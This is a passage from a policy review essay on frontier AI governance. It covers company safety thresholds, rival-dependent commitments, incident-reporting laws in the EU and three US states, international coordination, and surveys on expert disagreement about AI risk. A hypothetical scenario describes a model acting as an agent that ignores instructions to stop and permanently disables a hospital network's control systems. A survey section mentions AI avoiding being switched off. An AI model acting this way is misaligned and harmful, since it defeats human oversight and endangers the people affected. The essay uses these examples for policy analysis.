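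Anthropic had a similar problem with its upper threshold for biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, on a literal reading, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave the "significant help" that the threshold describes. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. The revision could be an honest correction of a badly written rule or one that merely suits the company. Readers could tell more easily if the new wording named a test result that would count as crossing the threshold.

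On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, met its Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. OpenAI therefore took expensive steps in response to a loosely worded threshold, before it was sure that the model had crossed it.

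Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy itself. The old version requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model that crosses a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about that version, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it says little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Specifying the required evidence in the rewrite would suggest that OpenAI had learned from the experience, while raising the Critical threshold or making the safeguards optional would suggest that it had come to find the old rule inconvenient.

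OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyber risk. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that its own tests supported this. Despite the rating, OpenAI planned to release the model widely while giving only a small group of testers access to its strongest cyber abilities, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

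New laws have also led companies to write additional policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet rules in California and the EU. The company now divides up severe risks in two different ways. The new framework has risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control, whereas the older policy tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks.

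### Commitments that depend on rivals

Most clauses that tie a company's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour date from before 2026. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without them. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy also allows comparisons with competitors, and Google DeepMind added a similar clause in September 2025. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it might not apply to a Meta model if a rival's was equally dangerous. Anthropic went further in 2026 by removing its commitment to pause unilaterally.

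The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. A careful company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence and prevent little harm. But small increases in risk can add up. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk, each can call its contribution marginal, even though together they raise the risk by 61%.

Conditional promises can also support cooperation, as they do in repeated games. However, the company clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote allow a company to relax when a rival does less, without committing it to match a rival that does more. Companies would also need comparable thresholds to know whether a rival had relaxed, which they often lack at present.

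### Planning for a joint response

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees some value in Anthropic's clause because others can learn from it in advance how the company might respond to an event, but he objects that it only describes how Anthropic would relax its safeguards. He argues that the policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. For example, if somebody stole a dangerous model, its developer might need cloud companies to refuse to run it, and they should discuss that before a theft happens.

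Mengesha argues that companies neglect disaster preparation because everyone benefits from a good response, but each company has to pay for its own monitoring, planning and standby staff. A detailed plan also limits what managers can do later and weakens the company's position in negotiations with regulators. As a result, each company prepares less than they would all like.

He proposes a public registry of scenarios. Companies and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Regulators could reward good plans with lighter supervision, and companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

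The same argument implies that companies would neglect prevention, since preventing a disaster benefits everyone at one company's expense, yet prevention fills most of the policies. A simpler explanation is that each company writes its own policy and covers what it controls. Joint plans might exist elsewhere, or might need a government to start them.

The neglect is also only partial. Stelling and colleagues found that NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, Amazon describes sharing information about threats with other companies and government agencies, and Anthropic and G42 firmly commit to sharing information with governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on responding to incidents and reporting them. But most of these measures concern what one company would do or whom it would tell, so they only partly answer Mengesha's complaint.

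The bonds could backfire, because a company that loses money whenever it fails to act on its own trigger has a reason to set the trigger very high or describe it vaguely. Reviewers could mark down such plans, but they would need to know what a good trigger looks like, the same problem that has delayed common thresholds.

Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out, that the plans could create false confidence, and that rivals will be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses, but he argues that even a partial exchange among willing organisations would reduce uncertainty. That seems plausible for plans that reveal little of commercial value, such as whom to call after a theft, but less so for a plan to halt a profitable model, which a company may not want its rivals or investors to see. His minimum version needs only some scenarios, willing participants,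 a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a few companies could try it and see whether reading each other's plans changes what they do in the exercises.

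## What comparisons of laws and international bodies show

Companies can change their own safety policies at any time, but they must obey the law wherever they do business. Several governments now require makers of advanced AI models to report serious incidents. These duties are fairly easy to compare because each law specifies who must report what, to whom, and by when.

### Reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice gives the details. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

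California's SB 53 was the first law in the United States on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025) in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*. New York and Illinois passed similar laws in 2026, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
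| Who must report | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model | As in California | As in California |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm, some deaths and injuries, and dangerous deception by a model | As in California | As in California |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
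| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines come from its code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) summarises. The California, New York and Illinois deadlines come from the laws themselves. California's reporting section is on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The other two laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

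The EU's AI Act covers more models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The New York and Illinois laws require every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous model therefore has less reason to comply.

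China's rules cover services rather than models. Its 2023 measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computing power the model used. Providers must stop illegal output, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules from November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant incident, and other network operators four hours.

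### One incident under four laws

Suppose a Californian company has a model that falls under the EU's rules and all three state laws, but does not offer it in China. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, the company learns that the model, working as an agent, ignored instructions to stop and permanently disabled a European hospital network's control systems, and that a patient has died.

The EU code allows two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first report must reach the AI Office by Wednesday. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, so it must notify New York's office and the two Illinois recipients by Thursday morning. California's deadline is 16 February. If more people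 are in imminent danger, all three states also require the company to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, though one call might satisfy all three.

Most of these duties repeat each other. The states require the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a short description. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events, the harm and the root cause, as well as updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company can obey all four sets of rules by sending everything by Wednesday, and reporting to five offices is affordable for any company with the money to train such a model.

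A company must still file a separate report with each office. California and New York would let a company follow a federal reporting rule instead, if their officials found it at least as strict. Illinois would do so only if the federal rule also required independent audits. None of the three state laws lets a company substitute another state's rule or the EU's.

The repetition may cause more trouble for people who want to learn from incidents. Starting in 2027, California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The hospital attack could appear in all three states' reports, and a reader might not be able to tell whether it was one incident or three.

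The laws also leave gaps. If a thief copies the model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the EU code requires the company to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The state laws count the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the company need not tell the state offices until then.

The states all have this gap because they use the same definition, so better coordination between them would not have prevented it. The EU wrote its rules separately and covered the theft. In this case, having more than one set of rules provides a useful check.

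Less dramatic harms can also fall outside the rules. A biased hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of people would not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. The EU treats such tools as high-risk systems, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed many of the duties for them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

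### Why the rules differ

A state legislature can give new tasks only to its own offices, so the company in the example has to write to many of them. Even within the EU, makers of high-risk systems and makers of general-purpose models have separate reporting duties, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. The EU has since simplified part of this. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, a 2026 amendment makes the AI Office that system's sole supervisor, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

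Domestic politics can push laws apart or together. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's. The governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* recounts. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its text from California. It kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original figures.)

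The three state laws are fairly uniform because the later states had a text to copy, so the states didn't have to negotiate an agreement. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls the three laws very similar apart from the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes them as building "a state-driven national standard".

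The division between the states and Washington is harder to overcome. IAPP reports that a White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, and which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. A single national rule could therefore be either weaker or stronger than what the states have now. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think that November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but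 will not end the patchwork. This is mainly a conflict of aims, because the two sides disagree about how much to regulate AI.

Rivalry between countries creates a similar problem. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the states leading in AI may be the most averse to global rules on it. For instance, states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

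### Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage

When several institutions could deal with an issue, governments and companies may engage in forum shopping, choosing the one most likely to give them what they want. Forum shopping, as Cihon and colleagues describe it, includes moving an issue to another body, leaving a body, creating a new one, and making several compete. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts by the UN's trade and development conference to deal with it, and pushed it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries.

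Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that looser rules apply to it, often by moving it. People warn about both practices in AI far more often than they document them, but there are some documented cases.

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, so its supporters moved the negotiations to the OECD to save it. Forum shopping can therefore help governance as well as weaken it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also hoped that changing forums would help when they threatened to leave the slow UN talks for a new forum, as campaigners against landmines had done successfully.

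The evidence about AI companies is weaker. Cihon and colleagues note that leading firms had representatives in the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority. The firms might have been forum shopping, or they might have found the OECD's work more relevant.

Uber's self-driving car tests are a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. In December 2016 Uber began testing the cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The permit might not have prevented the death, but the case shows that a company can move a risky AI project within days of a regulator's objection.

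Makers of general-purpose models would find it harder to avoid a law by moving if they want to keep their customers. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a company can't avoid it just by moving its headquarters. But a company that used a powerful model only internally could train and run it elsewhere. Regulatory arbitrage may therefore be a greater danger for unreleased models, which outsiders also know the least about.

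### The debate over centralisation

A single international body could leave governments and companies with fewer forums to choose from. Cihon and colleagues studied the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to identify other possible advantages and disadvantages of having a single body.

Some researchers see power as one advantage of centralised governance. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to amend the treaty.

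A central body could also save money. Separate organisations each need scarce machine-learning experts, and poorer states and civil society groups struggle to attend all their meetings.

Central institutions are slow to build. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI could change a great deal during negotiations of that length.

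A central body can also be fragile. Companies that want to influence the rules need to lobby only one institution, and its failure may discredit later attempts. Dividing authority among several bodies gives only partial protection, because the most powerful companies and states can afford to send people to all of them.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules deter states from joining, so rules that every state accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. A central body for AI would probably face the same trade-off, since it could achieve little without the leading AI states.

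Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. Their historical examples don't show how likely either outcome is. The WTO, their best example of a strong central body, had American support, so it may have succeeded more because of American power than because of centralisation. For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. The incident laws above do well on avoiding contradictions, moderately on cooperation and badly on filling gaps.

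The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that waiting for global governance is a mistake. The EU, China, US states and dozens of countries are building incompatible rules, which the article describes as the new reality rather than a failure. It predicts that institutions using AI, such as banks, hospitals and city governments, will make the important decisions.

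This is a good argument for rules on how people use AI. A medical regulator probably knows more about the risks of a diagnostic tool than a global AI agency would. The argument is much less convincing for stolen weights or a model that helps to make weapons, because one country's weak rules can endanger all the others. The article covers only the adoption of AI, so it doesn't really address such cases. The fact that global rules are unlikely also doesn't show that their absence is harmless.

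### Anchors and hooks

Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) propose a middle course of leaving the existing rules in place and connecting them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea and how officials and experts responded to it at an April 2026 meeting. In their proposal, an "anchor" is a document others can build on, such as a widely accepted set of definitions. A "hook" is an instrument that builds on an anchor and so links it to a different kind of rule or a different subject.

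The main example is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which came out of a G7 process and lets companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. Other instruments on identifying and managing risks can build on it, and it can also be linked to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. To link the two, officials would compare their questions, mark where one answer covers both, and list what is missing. A company could then reuse most of its work.

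The same method would suit incident reports. Officials could start from the EU's detailed report and mark which parts meet each state's requirements. The company in the hospital example would write one report, and each office would take what it needed. A shared incident number would prevent the same attack from being counted three times. The European Commission already tries to align its reporting rules for high-risk systems with an OECD framework where possible.

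The state laws contain clauses that would let companies follow a federal rule instead, but Congress has not passed one yet. If it did, the audit requirement in Illinois could still prevent a single federal rule from satisfying all three states.

Mapping the rules would not make them equally strict. New York chose to keep its 72-hour deadline when it adopted much of California's text, and a map would not change that. It would show that the state laws omit thefts of model weights that cause no harm, but legislators would still have to amend the laws to cover them.

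Participants at the meeting said that if too many documents become anchors, none will organise much, and that a map needs constant updating because the rules can change within a week. Some warned that harmonisation could lower standards to the minimum everyone accepts, and said governments should stay free to demand more. Others said that reconciling overlapping duties takes effort away from safety, and that this burden falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies.

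Tanner and colleagues report that participants thought jurisdictions differed mostly in language and infrastructure rather than goals. If the participants are right, anchors and hooks could achieve a lot. But people who attend a forum on AI cooperation are probably more inclined than most to see common goals, and the dispute between Washington and the states suggests that some differences are about goals.

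### The Manchester Compact

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the UN General Assembly created a regular dialogue on AI governance in 2025. Some governments also test models jointly and sponsor shared scientific reports.

Britain wants to add an agreement among the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been presenting the country as an honest broker since September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

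- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are broad enough that most governments could probably accept them, which may help secure a first agreement. But "quick" reporting could mean New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards include deadlines and definitions, it will be easier to judge whether the compact would change anything.

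Incident reporting might be a good place for governments to start coordinating. A common report form and a duty to disclose thefts of model weights should be easier to agree on than limits on development, because they would not require any government to slow its own AI industry.

Britain intends to seek this international agreement before introducing a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could keep British law from clashing with later global standards. But California adopted its own rules without waiting for Congress, and within a year two other states had adopted much the same ones. Other countries might likewise copy a British law, and it would still protect people in Britain if the G20 could not agree.

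## What surveys and experiments show about disagreement

The people behind differing laws and company policies may misunderstand each other, hold different beliefs or values, or side with their own group. These causes need different remedies. A glossary may help two people who use the same word differently, and new evidence may help two people who expect different things from AI, but neither will do much for someone who rejects an idea because of who proposed it. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to divisions among people working on AI risk, but surveys, interviews and laboratory experiments provide some evidence about all of them.

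### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a panel of AI experts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute pays them up to $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

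Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the main recruitment lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the overall results hardly changed. But weighting assumes that the company employees who answered have similar views to those who didn't.

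Most questions asked for a range as well as a best guess, so the team could divide the total spread of forecasts into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each forecast} + \text{variance between experts}.$$

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100 and the variance between the two experts is also 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total variance. Across the panel's questions, disagreement accounted for 51%. Comparing only their best guesses therefore makes experts look more opposed than they are, since both experts in the example would consider 20% quite possible.

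The four professions gave similar forecasts, which counts against the idea that each discipline has its own view of how AI will develop. However, the survey questions were mostly about topics such as investment, electricity use and scientific progress, not about which harms deserve attention. The policy group also combined people from AI Now and Data & Society, which mostly study AI's present effects on society, with people from GovAI and the Future of Life Institute. Averaging their answers could easily hide a division between the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

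Events can settle some of these disagreements. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. A solution found with AI's help would give the second group a reason to expect faster progress.

People do not always change their minds much, though. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

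### Different meanings of catastrophe

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely, partly because the experts are estimating different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers at banks and researchers at the Korean and UK AI safety institutes. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming organisations added no new safeguards.

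The forecasting panel's figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), look very different:

| Panel | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy | 21.5% by 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities alone |
| Forecasting, major harm | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 16% by 2031, from any AI-driven event |
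| Forecasting, global catastrophe | Death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years | 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, 1% if it progresses rapidly |

(The 16% combines two answers. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031.)

The definitions explain much of the gap between the first and last rows, since a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people. The gap between the first two rows is harder to explain this way. The forecasting panel's definition of major harm requires far fewer deaths than the Delphi panel's definition of catastrophe and the same financial loss, so major harm should be more likely. Yet the forecasters gave it a lower probability than the Delphi panel gave a catastrophe from a single kind of risk.

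Differences in method may explain some of this gap. The Delphi figure is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the forecasting figures are medians. The Delphi experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may specialise in what already alarms them. They also had to spread their probability over five levels of harm, and people given fixed categories tend to assign some probability to each. The intangible harms could account for some of the rest. It is therefore hard to tell how much the two panels really disagree, and the headline numbers alone don't show that they belong to opposing camps.

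Survey organisers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave a mistaken account of a question that had asked experts to predict what the panel itself would later say. The institute corrected the account after readers pointed out the mistake.

Saeri and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, the figure for each risk would have been 12.5%. No risk came close to a majority, and the leading ones include both present and future harms.

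The experts agreed much more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is encouraging because people can support the same duty for different reasons. Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about bioweapons might both want developers to report incidents. But the Delphi method encourages participants to converge, and it is much easier to agree that governments are responsible than to agree on what they should do.

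### Whether sceptics know the arguments

If disagreement comes from misunderstanding, people who know the arguments for AI risk should worry more about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The survey received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics and only about ten from safety researchers. (The largest survey of this kind, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had thousands of respondents. Field reports that roughly 40% of them gave a chance above 10% of catastrophic outcomes.)

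Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Opinions fell into two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a controllable tool and others seeing future AI as an agent that people might be unable to control. Those who knew the safety literature less well were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. For example, 41% of people who did not know much about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

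Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is weak. About 25 people knew "scalable oversight" well, so the 15% represents about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so their concern may have led to their knowledge. The safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs, probably account for some of the correlation.

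Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on opinions, but only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The result is a reason to doubt that one well-written explanation would end the dispute, but it is weak evidence about the effect of months of study or conversation.

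The survey suggests that slogans exaggerate the division. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a risk is smaller than campaigners claim and still want people to work on it. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and people in industry were the least likely to think so. Many of these respondents could presumably support joint safety work without first agreeing on the probability of disaster.

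### What opponents disagree about

Agree-or-disagree questions reveal little about the reasoning behind an opinion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for that reasoning in Lex Fridman podcast interviews, which often last two or three hours. They used nearly all the episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

The study used two language models to independently extract each guest's arguments about the risks and effects of AI, and a third to combine the results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The study then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, it looked for the premises on which the arguments differed. Some of these disagreements depend on others, so the study focused on the "root"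 disagreements, which would remain if the others were settled.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage AI's catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks no one can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a catastrophic failure.

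The results for three debates were:

| Debate | Opposed pairs that contradict each other | Roots: causal claims | Roots: forecasts | Roots: facts | Roots: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 37% | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 26% | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

(Disagreements over definitions make up the small remainder.)

The first column of figures is perhaps the study's best evidence about misunderstanding. Optimists and pessimists usually contradict each other on existential risk, but most of their opposing conclusions about jobs and relationships could be true together. For example, AI could eliminate many jobs, as one guest warns, and also make society richer, as another predicts. Some public arguments about these subjects may therefore be between people who have not noticed that their claims are compatible.

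When guests did contradict each other about existential risk or jobs, they mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. Values mattered more in the debate about relationships, but that debate was small and the difference was not statistically significant. In it, Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits, but he thought real human contact was preferable.

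Other research also points to causal beliefs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than about how fast AI would improve. The pace of progress does matter to estimates of catastrophe, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 2% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A collaboration between forecasters with opposing views on AI risk also traced their disagreement mostly to forecasts and causal models.

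The podcast study cannot show how common any view is among people working on AI risk, because one host chose the guests and they are not a representative sample. It also cannot show whether people's public arguments are their real reasons. For example, someone who works for an AI company might defend a commercial preference with a technical argument. The guests mostly talked to the host rather than to each other, and a direct conversation might have resolved some of their differences or exposed new ones. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review did not cover how the models later classified the disagreements.

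To account for values that speakers left unspoken, Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, and 42.5% of the value judgements in the data were inferred this way. But the choice of question may have hidden more differences in values than the guests' omissions did. Almost everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, so a debate about whether AI could cause it leaves little room for disagreement about values. Values would matter much more in deciding whether to delay a useful medical AI by two years to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Two people who agreed on every forecast could easily disagree about that, and many AI policy decisions are like this. The study is good evidence that optimists and pessimists both care about survival, but it doesn't show that they would agree on policy if they agreed on the facts.

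### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Some members of the AI ethics community object to arguments about existential risk mainly because they think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In October 2023, for example, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones diverts money and legislative attention. The worry is reasonable, because legislators have limited time and a company might much prefer a debate about future superintelligence to a rule about its current products. If the claim is true, the AI ethics and existential risk communities compete for money and attention, and part of the hostility between them reflects a real conflict of interest.

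*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction in about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

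This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that warnings about extinction make the public care less about discrimination or misinformation. It does not test whether those warnings divert funders' money or legislators' time. Someone answering a survey can express great concern about every problem, but a committee that spends its only free afternoon on bioweapons cannot also spend it on biased hiring tools. Reading a few headlines is also quite different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

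Warnings about existential risk may get too little public attention to distract much from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The team, who work for campaign and policy organisations, want campaigners to use these concerns to build support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This approach could give the safety and ethics communities a shared goal or lead them to compete for the same supporters.

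The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about extinction draw money and official attention away from AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after prominent warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. The US executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and privacy. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. None of these cases shows what would have happened without the warnings. A more informative study would compare funders that took up existential risk with similar funders that did not, to see whether the first group cut its spending on present harms.

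### An uncertain danger point

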